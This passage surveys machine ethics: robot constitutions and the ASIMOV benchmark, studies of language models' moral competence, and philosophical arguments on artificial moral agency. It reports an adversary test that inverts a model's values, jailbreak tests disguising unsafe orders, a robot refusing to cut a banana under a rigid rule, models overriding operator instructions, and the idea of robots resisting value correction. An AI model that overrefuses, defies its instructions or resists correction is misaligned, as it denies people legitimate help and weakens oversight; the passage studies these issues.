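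Stories leave out much of what makes blame difficult in ordinary life. The reader knows for certain that four miners will die, that the robot understood this and that it had a choice. After a real accident, people would have to find out whether the robot had seen the miner or whether its brakes or software had failed, and they would also hear from the manufacturer. Kahn's students faced a real robot, but for only 15 minutes and with only $20 at stake, so their reactions are weak evidence of how people would respond to a robot they had lived with for years. Malle and Scheutz themselves expect people's responses to change as robots become more common. It would help to observe whether people who have been wronged by a robot argue with it, try to teach it, or ignore it and complain to its manufacturer.

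## Robots run by language models: written constitutions and tests of moral competence

The repair robot in the train story understood far more than most real robots have. The Andersons' Nao, for example, had only three duties and some figures from a doctor. A robot that runs on a language model starts with much more, because the model has learned from a vast amount of human writing. Before anyone connects it to a robot, the model can already use words such as "reckless" and "consent" and describe how people behave in libraries.

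### From an instruction to a movement

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics system divides the work between two models. As Parada (2026) explains in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, one model reasons about the task and the other moves the robot:

1. The reasoning model takes in a person's instruction and the camera images, and works out the steps of the task.
2. It hands each step to the action model, which turns words and images into commands for the motors.
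3. It watches the result, corrects any step that fails, and continues until the task is done.

When someone asked the humanoid robot Apollo 2 to put a watering can into the green bin on the bottom shelf, it walked to a table, picked up the can, carried it to the shelves and put it in the bin. The reasoning model also stops the robot if a person comes too close.

In 2009, roboticists said they couldn't build Asimov's laws into a robot because nobody knew how to program laws written in English. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues recall this in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) and point out that language models have removed the obstacle. An engineer can now type a rule in English and put it before every request. Training also gives a language model the moral vocabulary in Malle and Scheutz's five-part framework, and much of the knowledge of norms. It is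 harder to find out whether a robot will use this knowledge when it acts.

Robots of this kind already work in factories. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced the newest version of the system on 10 November. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports that Apollo 2 used it on working production lines in Hungary and Germany, where it took metal brackets out of bins and arranged them in trays in the order each car needed, succeeding 96% of the time. The new version also checks the robot's reasoning for dangers while the robot acts. In Google DeepMind's tests, the robot completed tasks safely 33% more often with obstacles nearby and 43% more often with people nearby.

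General-purpose language models can also control robots, within limits. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a test in which models control a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Researchers at Anthropic found that such models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a pre-trained controller. In *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* (July 2026), The Next Web still judged robots far from ready for the home.

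### How to generate a constitution

A robot constitution is a written set of rules or values, in ordinary language, that guides or checks a robot's actions. Google DeepMind wrote an early one by hand for AutoRT, a system for gathering training data. According to OODA Loop, Asimov's laws inspired it, and it told the model to avoid tasks that involved humans or animals. Sermanet and colleagues thought that handwritten rules would miss too many unusual dangers, so they had AI models write the rules instead:

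1. They took an ordinary photograph of a home or office from a robot's camera or a person's.
2. A model proposed a dangerous addition, such as a chainsaw on the table, and an image generator put it in the picture.
3. The model imagined several situations that fitted the new picture, with good, bad and neutral instructions for each. Picking up the chainsaw might be right for a robot demolishing a wooden structure, but not for a robot butler clearing the dinner table.
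4. It wrote rules to prevent the bad outcomes, for example "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being."

They compare this process to nightmares, which may help people rehearse for threats they rarely meet.

The result is a very long list of rules. To turn it into a constitution, a program goes through the list and adds each rule only if the constitution doesn't already cover it and it creates no ethical conflict. A model can then amend each rule by inventing a case in which the rule gives the wrong answer and rewriting the rule to fit. For example, a robot that strictly followed Asimov's first law might refuse to perform life-saving surgery, because surgery injures the patient. The amended law requires the robot to minimise harm. The model repeats this until it finds no more counterexamples or reaches a set number of rounds.

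The Andersons' program left every contradiction to an ethicist, but here a language model both generates the objection and resolves it. Sermanet and colleagues sensibly want people to review and edit every constitution before a robot uses it, but their best one has about 298,000 characters, the length of a short novel, and few people would check it closely.

### What the ASIMOV benchmark measures

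To compare constitutions, Sermanet and colleagues built a set of tests called ASIMOV. Some questions come from the altered photographs. Others come from injury reports from about 100 American hospitals, including one about a ten-year-old whose mother gave her synthetic dye instead of liquid medicine. A third group consists of dilemmas, many of them from science fiction. The model usually has to decide whether an instruction is undesirable or, if it has a constitution, whether the instruction violates that constitution. Its score is the percentage of answers that agree with human judgments.

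The researchers also ran an "adversary" version, in which they told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good but still obey its constitution strictly. They wanted to measure how much protection the constitution itself offers if someone has corrupted the model. The results below are for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Constitution | Characters | Normal | Adversary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
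| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Nine rules from Anthropic | 559 | 86.4% | 69.8% | 78.1% |
| "Good Person", amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 128 rules from science fiction | 17,413 | 83.9% | 79.6% | 81.7% |
| 128 rules from images, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The best average, 84.3%, is mostly due to results in the adversary version. Under normal conditions, the longest constitution improved on having none by only about four points, and the two-line "Good Person" did slightly better. Long constitutions are more useful when the model's judgment has gone wrong, because a specific rule leaves less to interpret. For example, a robot can obey a rule against leaving a fenced area without any idea of what is good. But this advantage is somewhat inflated, because the model without a constitution was asked a different question, which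 the adversary's instructions could reverse more easily.

Amending the rules didn't always help either. Ten rounds of amendments raised the score of one set of 32 generated rules from 68.7% to 81.3%, but lowered the score of Asimov's laws from 75.1% to 67.7%.

A live demonstration showed how rules can override common sense. The model monitored a video call and checked instructions against its constitution. It correctly allowed someone to cut a banana and objected to cutting a hand. Another time, it objected to cutting the banana because one of its rules protected fragile items. It also objected to cutting an egg, which it classed as a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues don't count the egg as a failure, because people disagree about it too. Moor found that computers lacked common sense. This model probably had enough of it to recognize that people cut bananas, but the rule about fragile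 items took priority.

Google DeepMind has since made the tests more like a robot's work. ASIMOV-Agentic, from July 2026, tests whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when it is unsure. ASIMOV-Jailbreak, released with Gemini Robotics 2.5, tests whether people can trick a robot into doing something dangerous by disguising an unsafe order. Infobae reports that Gemini 4 Argon, the language model that now supervises the robot's decisions, resisted 99.5% of these attempts, compared with 82% for the earlier reasoning model. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* gives 98.8% and 73.5%. A robot that refused every order would also resist every attempt, so a high score is useful only if the robot still carries out safe orders.

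OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude apply the same method to language models in general. Both are published documents that set out in ordinary language how a model should behave. A company can include such a document in the prompt. It can also use the document in training, by having a model criticise and revise its own answers according to the document's principles and then training on the revised answers.

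*Governing AI through character*, a study of Anthropic's public texts, objects that these documents reduce moral disagreement to short principles. Words such as "helpful" and "harmless" can conflict in a single case and mean different things to different groups, yet the company chooses the principles and decides which of the model's disagreements count as misbehaviour. Sermanet and colleagues avoid part of this problem by refusing to recommend one constitution for every robot, because laws and customs differ, but somebody still has to choose the constitution for each place.

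### Right answers and right reasons

An ASIMOV score counts right answers, regardless of how the model produced them. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes moral performance, the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, the ability to produce them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Malle and Scheutz use "moral competence" more broadly, to include things like explaining oneself and criticising others. A model shows competence in the narrower sense if it advises against lying to a friend because the lie would hurt the friend, but only performance if it gives that advice because the word "lie" usually comes before disapproval.

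It is hard to tell from outside whether a model is reasoning about a moral case or reproducing patterns from its training data. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem. A sensible answer to the trolley problem is weak evidence of reasoning, because philosophers have published many discussions of it that the model could be reproducing.

Another difficulty is moral multidimensionality. Making a good decision means weighing many considerations at once, some of them not moral, and ignoring details that don't matter. Whether you may borrow a neighbour's car without asking depends on how badly somebody needs to get to hospital and whether you can drive, but not on the colour of the car. A test that changes one factor at a time can miss how the factors work together.

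Models also serve people around the world with different moral views. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) consider this the most serious problem, because a model can answer from several incompatible perspectives instead of having a stable one of its own. They also distinguish moral competence from moral agency and moral status, so a model can be morally competent without being a person.

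Haas and colleagues recommend both adversarial tests, which try to expose a facsimile of moral competence, and confirmatory tests, which look for positive evidence of the real thing. They care about the difference because competence "is likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale", as they write in a passage quoted by UAB, one co-author's university. Nobody can test a model on every case it will meet, but if it gets cases right for the right reasons, it will probably handle new ones well too.

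### Hiding the morally relevant details

The usual test cases make moral judgment easier than it is in life. They leave out irrelevant details, use loaded words like "steal" and end with a clear dilemma, so a model hardly has to identify what matters morally. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could judge cases without this help.

Their first experiment used 12 published cases. Six language models and a group of ordinary people identified the morally relevant features of each case, weighted them, explained why they mattered, reached a judgment and said what else they would want to know. Then 590 other people compared the answers in pairs, without being told which came from a model. The second experiment used 12 new cases, which the researchers stripped of morally loaded language and filled with irrelevant details. Professional philosophers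 also answered these, and 586 people judged the results.

The researchers gave each model a score, β, for each task. A score of 0 means that judges liked its answers as much as the ordinary people's. The chance that a judge prefers the model's answer is

1 / (1 + e^(−β))

GPT-4o scored 0.33 for identifying the relevant features in the published cases, so judges would prefer its answer about 58% of the time. Converting the other scores in the same way gives these results:

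| Model | Published cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference |
| GPT-o1 | 56% | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek Chat | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

On the published cases, no model did clearly worse than people at any of the five tasks. On the new cases, three models did worse than people at picking out what mattered, and two of those also did worse at weighting it. The models were about as good as people at explaining why the features they had picked out mattered. Kilov and colleagues conclude that earlier tests overestimated the models because the relevant features had already been picked out in those tests.

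That is plausible, but the differences are modest, and the two experiments used different stories, so the irrelevant details may not explain the whole drop. The people also had an advantage, because the researchers used only the best human answer to each case. The philosophers did no better than anyone else. Philosophical training may not help people notice what matters, or the judges may have been unable to recognise a better answer.

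One of the researchers, Seth Lazar, later argued that some tests make models look worse at moral reasoning than they are. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) re-examined a benchmark in which philosophers had written a checklist of considerations for each dilemma. When models wrote freely about a dilemma, they covered only about 60 to 75% of the checklist. Zhu and Lazar instead asked the models to write checklists too. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, the checklists from three leading models covered 84 to 89% of the philosophers' considerations.

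They also found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria were more specific than the benchmark's instructions allowed. Rewriting these criteria raised the models' average score from 70.9 to 89.3. One language model did the rewriting and another did the marking, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

Small models wrote checklists almost as complete as those of the leading models. This supports the view that models acquire knowledge of moral considerations through training, but it also suggests that listing those considerations is relatively easy. Zhu and Lazar accept that a model that does well on tidy dilemmas may still fail when it has to pick out what matters for itself. They cite work in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30%. They also cite a test using videos filmed from a person's point of view, in which models did far worse than people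 at understanding norms. The video test is closest to a robot's situation, because a robot has to notice what matters in what it sees.

### The same dilemma in other words

Testing whether a model notices the morally relevant features of a situation usually requires someone to decide which features those are. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) avoids this by checking whether the features a model picks out stay the same when something morally irrelevant changes. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, September 2026) applies a similar idea to models' behavior.

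They put nine models in charge of three simulated jobs, each of which ended in a choice between two defensible actions:

- At a chemical plant with a leak, an engineer asks the model to intervene, but its instructions are to wait for legal review.
- In technical support, the model may recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who has already turned one down because of the cost.
- At a financial company, a customer wants a direct answer about data policies, but the model is supposed to send a link to the policy.

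The researchers wrote each scenario in five different wordings and at five levels of seriousness. For instance, the price of the upgrade rose from a trivial fee to half the customer's monthly pension. In other versions, they added information that made one action clearly right, such as a manager's permission to stop the leak. Each model made 10,500 decisions.

Libert and colleagues did not say which choice was right in the dilemmas. They looked for four properties that they think any coherent set of values would produce:

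- Stability: a change of wording alone doesn't change how often the model takes an action.
- Monotonicity: as the stakes rise, that rate stays level or moves in one direction, without going back and forth.
- Decisiveness: the model doesn't choose as if it were tossing a coin. If it takes the action a proportion p of the time, it scores 1 − 4p(1 − p), which is 0 for an even split and 1 if it always or never acts.
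- Pareto viability: when everyone involved prefers one option and the authorities permit it, the model chooses that option. If it does so a proportion c of the time, it scores 2c − 1.

They multiplied the four scores and took the fourth root, so a zero on any of them makes the total zero. These are the totals for five of the models, along with the largest change that rewording alone produced:

| Model | Leak | Data policy | Upgrade | Average | Largest change from rewording |
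|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 88 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 99 points |
| Mistral Large | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 46 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 77 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 97 points |

A change of 99 points means the model almost always took an action under one wording and almost never under another, although nothing morally relevant had changed. For eight of the nine models, rewording changed the result by more than 50 points at least once. Doing well in one job also didn't predict doing well in another.

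The stakes influenced the models' choices, often sensibly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the cheapest upgrade 96% of the time and the most expensive one 2% of the time. It was perfectly decisive in the data scenario because it always gave the customer a direct answer, even when the legal team had said the internal documents contained errors and the customer had asked for the link. It chose correctly in only about 72% of the clear cases in that scenario but still got the highest total of any model. Libert and colleagues admit that their measure could reward rigid rule-following.

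The tests are too limited to support their suggestion that language-model agents are not yet the kind of thing that people can align with human values at all. The researchers used only three scenarios, and they measured the effect of rewording only in dilemmas where both actions were defensible, so small influences were most likely to tip the decision. They also didn't put people through the same scenarios, and people's choices can depend on wording too. The tests used text alone, and companies have released stronger models since. Still, a 99-point swing is far too large to dismiss and would be alarming in a machine that hands out medicine.

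### Is reliable conduct enough?

Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, thinks that a system's inner workings shouldn't decide whether people may use it. Brophy assumes that language models have no moral understanding and are not moral agents, and would judge them by whether they respond to morally relevant factors, accept correction, give people satisfactory explanations and reliably approximate how a human moral agent would act. Brophy criticises Malle and Scheutz's standard of moral competence for demanding inner capacities that language models lack. The criticism is a little unfair to Malle, who set consciousness aside and wanted to test robots with the people who would live with them.

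Brophy proposes ten criteria. Moral concordance means that a system consistently acts in line with widely accepted principles, and context sensitivity means that it adjusts to the situation instead of applying rules rigidly. Normative integrity means that it keeps to its values despite biases in its training data. The other criteria are metaethical awareness, resilience, trustworthiness, corrigibility, partial transparency, functional autonomy and moral imagination. Brophy applies them to an imaginary self-driving bus and admits that several are hard to measure.

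The criterion of partial transparency is the most debatable. Language models often construct an explanation after making a decision, and it may not describe how they reached it. Brophy accepts such explanations if they are intelligible and morally sound, and calls them "sound confabulation". They may satisfy a listener, but they are little use for correcting the robot's behaviour, because correcting a reason that played no part in a decision won't necessarily change what the robot does next time.

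In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, which Brophy cites, participants rated a language model's moral evaluations above those written by people, although they could still tell which were which. This is better evidence that the model writes persuasively than that it would act reliably.

Brophy is right that a machine can do useful work before anyone settles whether it understands morality, as hospital equipment already does. But reliability is a demanding standard, and Libert and colleagues tested only behaviour, so their results count against the models on Brophy's own terms. Brophy wants to allow some variation because good judgment depends on context, but rewording doesn't change the relevant context.

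The two positions are also closer than they seem. Haas and colleagues value competence largely because it predicts performance in untested cases, and Brophy could accept it as evidence of reliability without requiring it. They would still disagree about a model that passed every behavioural test if nobody could discover why it passed. Brophy would allow people to use it, with safeguards, while Haas and colleagues would hesitate to call it morally competent. Brophy's answer seems good enough for a job with narrow limits, such as sorting brackets. The reasons for a model's behaviour matter more in a home, where the next situation may resemble nothing in the tests.

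Suppose the patient refuses a heart pill, and the care robot follows one of the constitutions that Google DeepMind generated from images. Its rules require the robot to put people's safety first, obtain consent before acting and ask a human supervisor about unfamiliar situations. The robot would probably ask why the patient was refusing and then call the nurse. Brophy would have testers run the robot through many refusals, and would let it into the home if it acted as a good carer would, accepted correction and gave sound explanations. Haas and colleagues would also want to know why it called the nurse. Testers could check that its response stayed the same when they reworded the refusal or changed the colour of the pill, but changed when they replaced the heart drug with a mild painkiller. They could also have the patient mention feeling sick an hour earlier, in the middle of a story about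 a grandchild, and see whether the robot connected the nausea with the pill.

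## The argument that full moral agency is hard but reachable

Brophy would let a reliable robot into the home without first deciding whether it was a moral agent. Other philosophers want to settle that question, and some of them think a robot could one day act on moral considerations and properly answer for what it does. The case for this view goes roughly as follows:

1. Moral agency consists of several capacities, such as recognising moral reasons and controlling one's own actions.
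2. What matters about each capacity is what it does, not what it is made of.
3. Nobody has shown that any of them needs a living body.
4. Researchers can measure progress on each of them.
5. So moral agency is a difficult goal, but one that philosophers and engineers can work towards together.

Moor answered the objection that there is no algorithm for ethics by pointing out that people manage without one. Engineers could in principle give a robot an equivalent of whatever procedure people use. Moor also thought that a robot without empathy could infer what people feel from a database of human needs and the behaviour that signals them. But Moor was defending explicit ethical agents, and was much less hopeful about full ones. Malle divided moral competence into parts that engineers can build and test, but didn't treat them as conditions for being a moral agent.

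The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. One car can be very cheap and another very safe, but that doesn't mean any car can be both. Similarly, engineers might be able to build each capacity but not combine them. Gudmunsen's doctoral thesis at the University of Leeds, *Artificial Moral Agency* (2023), argues that present systems have this problem and proposes a way round it.

### Intentional, responsive and autonomous

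Gudmunsen holds that a moral agent must be able to respond to moral reasons and to be responsible for a fairly wide range of actions. Gudmunsen concludes that these abilities require an agent to be intentional, responsive to moral reasons and autonomous.

An intentional agent has states that are about something, such as beliefs and goals. On Gudmunsen's view, a state is a belief if it functions as one, whatever it is made of. Many philosophers already attribute beliefs and goals to groups such as companies on this basis. By this standard, many artificial systems now have beliefs and goals, so this condition is the easiest to meet. But unlike robots, companies have human members, and can respond to moral reasons because those members can.

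Gudmunsen defines a moral reason as any reason that plays a part in a plausible moral theory. Someone who helps a neighbour out of concern is responding to a moral reason, but someone who helps only to stop the neighbour pestering them is not. A machine would have to respond to moral reasons about as well as an ordinary adult, so recognising just one or two kinds would not be enough. It wouldn't have to be able to state its reasons, since a person who cannot speak may respond to other people's needs perfectly well. Moor wanted to ask robots for a good justification, but giving one would be evidence of the ability to respond to moral reasons, not part of that ability.

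Autonomy here means governing oneself. Engineers call a drone autonomous if nobody is steering it, but the drone doesn't choose its own aims. Gudmunsen requires autonomy because people are responsible only for what they control. Autonomy requires only the capacity for self-government, so a prisoner in chains who can do almost nothing is still a moral agent.

Moor's full ethical agents also had consciousness and free will. Gudmunsen does not require consciousness, and requires only a kind of freedom that an agent could have even if every event had a cause. A robot that met Gudmunsen's conditions would be answerable in the way an adult is, but might not be a full ethical agent in Moor's sense.

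### Does moral understanding need consciousness?

Himma thinks deliberation and blame presuppose consciousness, and Véliz uses moral zombies to argue that a being without feelings could not act for moral reasons. Gudmunsen objects that the zombie argument proves nothing, because only people who already think moral agency requires consciousness will find it obvious that a zombie lacks it. Someone who believed in phlogiston, which chemists once thought burning things released, would feel equally sure that a fireplace without phlogiston could not hold a fire.

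Gudmunsen then adapts Coeckelbergh's point that nobody can inspect another mind. As it stands, that point is too strong. People have good grounds for thinking that other people are conscious, because they have similar brains and behave in similar ways. Gudmunsen therefore limits the argument to non-humans:

- People don't know which non-humans are conscious.
- So they can't take consciousness into account when deciding which non-humans are moral agents.
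- So consciousness can't be a condition of moral agency for non-humans.

The obvious reply is that a condition can hold even if nobody can check it. The philosopher Leonard Dung, writing about moral status, points out that water would still be H₂O if most of it were impossible to test. Gudmunsen answers with an imaginary planet where half of what people call "water" is H₂O and half is another substance, and nobody can ever tell which is which. It would be strange to say they misuse the word half the time, so it must cover both substances.

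That seems right about the planet, but its inhabitants know nothing that connects their word with H₂O in particular, whereas we know that human moral agents are conscious. People also keep some conditions they can't always check. Murder requires intent, even though nobody may ever find out whether a particular death was murder if the killer is dead.

Gudmunsen also thinks it would be unfairly human-centred to keep a condition that people can apply only to themselves. But someone who doesn't know whether a robot is conscious, and so doesn't know whether it is a moral agent, hasn't excluded robots. The argument shows that a consciousness condition would be very inconvenient, but not that moral agency doesn't require consciousness.

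### A sense of justice without feeling

A more promising approach is to ask what consciousness would add. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) do this using the political philosopher John Rawls's account of the person. For Rawls, anyone with two "moral powers" counts as a full and equal member of society. The first is a sense of justice, meaning the capacity to understand fair terms of cooperation, apply them and act from them. The second is the capacity to form, revise and pursue a view of what makes one's life worthwhile. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither power requires sentience, which they define as the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad.

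The sense of justice is the power closest to moral agency. Understanding and applying principles of justice are the easier parts to attribute to a machine. A system understands the principles if it knows what they require, and applies them if it can judge, for example, whether a proposed law would violate some group's basic liberties. Acting *from* them seems to need more, because Rawls wanted citizens to be committed to fairness and not merely to comply while it suits them.

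Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that this mattered to Rawls because calculating citizens would abandon the rules as soon as the balance of power shifted in their favour. Society needs commitment that holds when circumstances change, and a system without feelings could have it. Researchers could test for it by placing the system in a majority and then in a minority, and checking whether it followed the same principles in both. The test isn't foolproof, because the system might recognise it as a test. But human motives are uncertain too. Kant thought that people could never be sure they had acted purely from duty.

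Howells-Whitaker and Lazar conclude that it is conceptually possible for a non-sentient AI system to have a sense of justice, but they don't think any current system does.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reject the objection that real understanding requires sentience, comparing it to insisting that only sparkling wine from Champagne is champagne. If a system keeps to fair terms and can justify its conduct to others, the objector has to explain what sentience would add. They also imagine a system with both moral powers that acquires about as much sentience as a shrimp has. If sentience were required, that small addition would raise the system's standing from that of a chair to that of a citizen.

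Véliz could reply that moral understanding requires much richer feelings than a shrimp's. Rawls also designed his account to avoid disputed claims about the mind, so its lack of a sentience requirement isn't surprising. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar recognise that resting their case on this omission would be too easy, so they look at what each power is for.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's emphasis on reliability causes a different problem. They include software that intercepts a system's forbidden actions among the mechanisms that could play the role of commitment. But if a guard stops a thief every time, the thief reliably steals nothing and still has no sense of justice. Reliable conduct is enough only if the principle itself produces it. Adding this condition makes their case much stronger, and they suggest that researchers could check whether it is met by examining and altering the system's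 internal representations.

An unfeeling system, then, could plausibly grasp moral reasons and act on them. It is harder to say whether it could deserve blame as well as learn from it. If deserving blame means deserving to feel bad, a system that cannot feel bad cannot deserve blame. This seems to me the best remaining reason to keep consciousness as a condition for moral agency.

### A machine that copies good decisions

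If a moral agent needn't feel anything, current systems must lack something else. Gudmunsen uses a thought experiment, the Moral Decision Machine, to identify what. The machine has a huge database of moral decisions people have made, which records each situation and what the person did. Given a new situation, it finds a record that matches in every relevant respect and does what that person did.

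Gudmunsen argues that this machine responds to moral reasons about as well as people do. It would repeat their mistakes, but occasional mistakes don't stop people from being moral agents. It would be helpless without its database, just as people are without their brains. The records wouldn't have to match each new situation exactly, because a record of a driver looking at a phone could stand in for other distracted drivers.

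Much of the difficulty is hidden in that last step. To know that the phone matters and the colour of the car doesn't, the machine must already be able to pick out what is morally relevant. Some of the language models that Kilov and colleagues tested did worse than people at this. Still, Gudmunsen only needs to show that such a machine is possible, and a system that was good enough at judging relevance could work this way.

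Gudmunsen thinks the machine's real defect is that it never makes up its own mind. Philosophers call this moral deference. In an example by Alison Hills, Eleanor has always enjoyed meat but realises that eating it raises moral questions. She asks a friend, who is usually reliable, and accepts that eating meat is wrong because the friend says so. Many people feel there is a problem with this, even if the friend is right.

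Hills thinks the trouble is that Eleanor doesn't grasp the reasons. She might fail to see, for instance, that eating chicken is wrong too. Other philosophers say it is very hard to identify a moral expert. Gudmunsen relies on another explanation, that a person who takes moral beliefs on trust isn't guided by values of their own. The Moral Decision Machine takes everything on trust, so although it responds to moral reasons, it isn't autonomous and can't be responsible for what it does.

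Gudmunsen suggests that many real systems also defer, including those that learn from human feedback and, as a possible borderline case, language models that learn from human writing. If so, the usual way of making a machine responsive to moral reasons also keeps it from being autonomous.

The charge of moral deference fits the Moral Decision Machine better than it fits a language model. A language model learns from vegetarians and butchers alike rather than relying on one friend's word, and it may then have to judge a case that none of them discussed. Children also begin by absorbing what adults tell them, and even critics of moral deference don't usually object to that. But children later question some of what they absorbed. A model that could do the same, and then hold to its conclusions, would have a decent claim to have stopped deferring.

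### Does being designed rule out autonomy?

Even a robot that questioned what it had learned might do so only because somebody designed it to. The philosophers Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä, whom Gudmunsen discusses at length, think that this rules out responsibility, however capable the robot is, because programming a robot's character is too much like manipulating a person.

The comparison draws on a well-known example by Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who loves working hard. Her colleague Beth has wider interests and works less. This annoys the dean, who has a team of scientists rewire Beth's values to match Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann and is happy to. The two women value the same things and reason in the same way, yet many people feel that Ann is responsible for how she lives and that Beth no longer is. If this is right, autonomy depends partly on how people came to have their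 values. A robot gets all of its values from other agents, much as Beth got her new ones.

Gudmunsen thinks the usual reply, that genes and upbringing shape people too, isn't enough, because it doesn't account for Beth's case. Some philosophers, such as Harry Frankfurt, say that history is irrelevant and accept that agents like Beth are responsible. John Martin Fischer thinks history matters, but treats manipulating an adult differently from creating an agent with certain values from the start. The scientists overrode values that Beth already had, whereas a new robot has none to override.

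Gudmunsen instead proposes that an agent isn't autonomous in doing something if another agent's action is its causal source. The causal source is whatever the action depends on most reliably. When you go home, the source is normally your own decision, because you would have stayed if you had decided to stay. If a kidnapper was going to take you home whatever you decided, the source is the kidnapper's action.

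By this test, the scientists are the source of Beth's long hours. Parents aren't the source of most of what their child does, because chance and evolution determine what the child inherits, and upbringing controls only part of the rest. But a robot's designers usually are the source of what it does, because if they had wanted it to act differently, they would have built it to do so.

This gives a principled difference between robots and people, but it has an awkward consequence. If Beth had been changed in exactly the same way by walking through a freak electrical field, she would still be autonomous, because no agent would have been involved. Gudmunsen accepts this. But Beth had no more say over the electrical field than over the scientists, and it is hard to see why she should answer for her new values in one case and not in the other. The test may be better for working out whether somebody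 else is to blame, as the dean is when the scientists change her.

Gudmunsen also denies that designers could simply build a robot to choose its own aims, because they would still have to give it a particular body and brain, and the details of its actions would trace back to those choices. This seems too strict. If two identical robots spent ten years in different homes and came to value different things, the design alone would not explain the difference. A robot's design limits what it can do, as anatomy limits what people can do, but these limits aren't the source of what robots or people choose.

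### Letting moral agents evolve

Gudmunsen concludes that ordinary design undermines autonomy, but that an artificial agent could be autonomous if its actions had their source in something other than an agent. Chance is one candidate, but an agent with randomly generated desires would probably not be coherent. The remaining candidate is evolution, so Gudmunsen looks to artificial life, a field in which researchers evolve artificial systems.

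The path follows the way human beings came to respond to moral reasons, which Gudmunsen divides into three kinds of capacity:

- Biological capacities are common in nature. Even bees respond to some moral reasons, but not to enough of them to be moral agents. Artificial organisms could evolve these readily.
- Psychological capacities are also fairly common in nature, but harder to evolve artificially.
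- Conceptual capacities, such as thinking in terms of right and wrong, are the bottleneck. Only one species on Earth has evolved them to the necessary degree, and nobody has a dependable way of evolving them in a machine.

The designers would have to interfere very little. Existing machine-learning methods that borrow ideas from evolution probably don't qualify, because the designers' choices still explain the result better than evolution does. To provide the conceptual capacities, Gudmunsen considers adding something by other means, but admits that this could reduce the agent's autonomy.

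So the original difficulty returns. Agents that evolve with little interference may never acquire moral concepts, but if engineers supply those concepts, the agents may not be autonomous. Gudmunsen thinks partial success would still be valuable, because it would let people compare their morality with one that isn't human.

Suppose a care robot accepts a patient's refusal of a pill because carers did so in the cases it learned from. On Gudmunsen's account, the robot may be responding to a good reason, the patient's right to decide, but it is relying on other people's judgment and can't be responsible for the result. A robot that had evolved its own concern for others could be responsible if the patient ended up in hospital. But its concern might not extend to a patient's nausea, and it might not care about refusals at all.

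Engineers need this detour only if Gudmunsen is right that being designed gives an agent the wrong kind of history for autonomy. If Frankfurt is right that history is irrelevant, or Fischer is right that creating an agent's values differs from overriding them, engineers could design an autonomous agent directly. The objection from design therefore defeats the whole project only if every artificial agent has the wrong kind of history, even one that evolved.

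### Values that others can rewrite

A related objection is that a robot's manufacturer can retrain it overnight. If somebody else can replace a robot's values whenever they like, it seems odd to call those values its own.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar answer a related worry, that a system can't be the author of values it got from training. Education and culture also limit which ways of life people find appealing or even comprehensible, but people still count as choosing for themselves, partly because they can revise the values they grew up with. They argue that an AI system could do this too, perhaps more easily, since it would lack many of the psychological habits that make people cling to their views.

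This doesn't quite cover rewriting by someone else, but Beth's case helps. Her values were still her own while the scientists could change them but hadn't yet done so. The mere possibility of rewriting an agent's values therefore doesn't make them any less the agent's own.

Frequent rewriting is more of a problem. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think that a person must last long enough to have stable commitments, and they aren't sure that anything could be a person for only a few minutes. A robot whose priorities changed with every software update could hardly make a promise. Someone who blamed it on Tuesday for harm it caused on Monday might be talking to a machine that no longer had the values it had acted on.

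Manufacturers could reduce this problem by correcting a robot with reasons it can assess, as people correct each other, instead of editing its values directly. But the robot could then reject good corrections as well as bad ones. Making its values harder for manufacturers to change strengthens its claim to own them, but also makes the robot harder to repair if those values turn out to be wrong.

### What current systems have changed

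Language models have greatly weakened Moor's worry that computers lack common sense. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar observe that the leading models can explain all the major systems of moral philosophy well enough to pass a graduate examination and identify what matters morally in new cases. Unless these models have feelings, their performance is good evidence that a system can acquire a great deal of moral knowledge without feelings or a living body.

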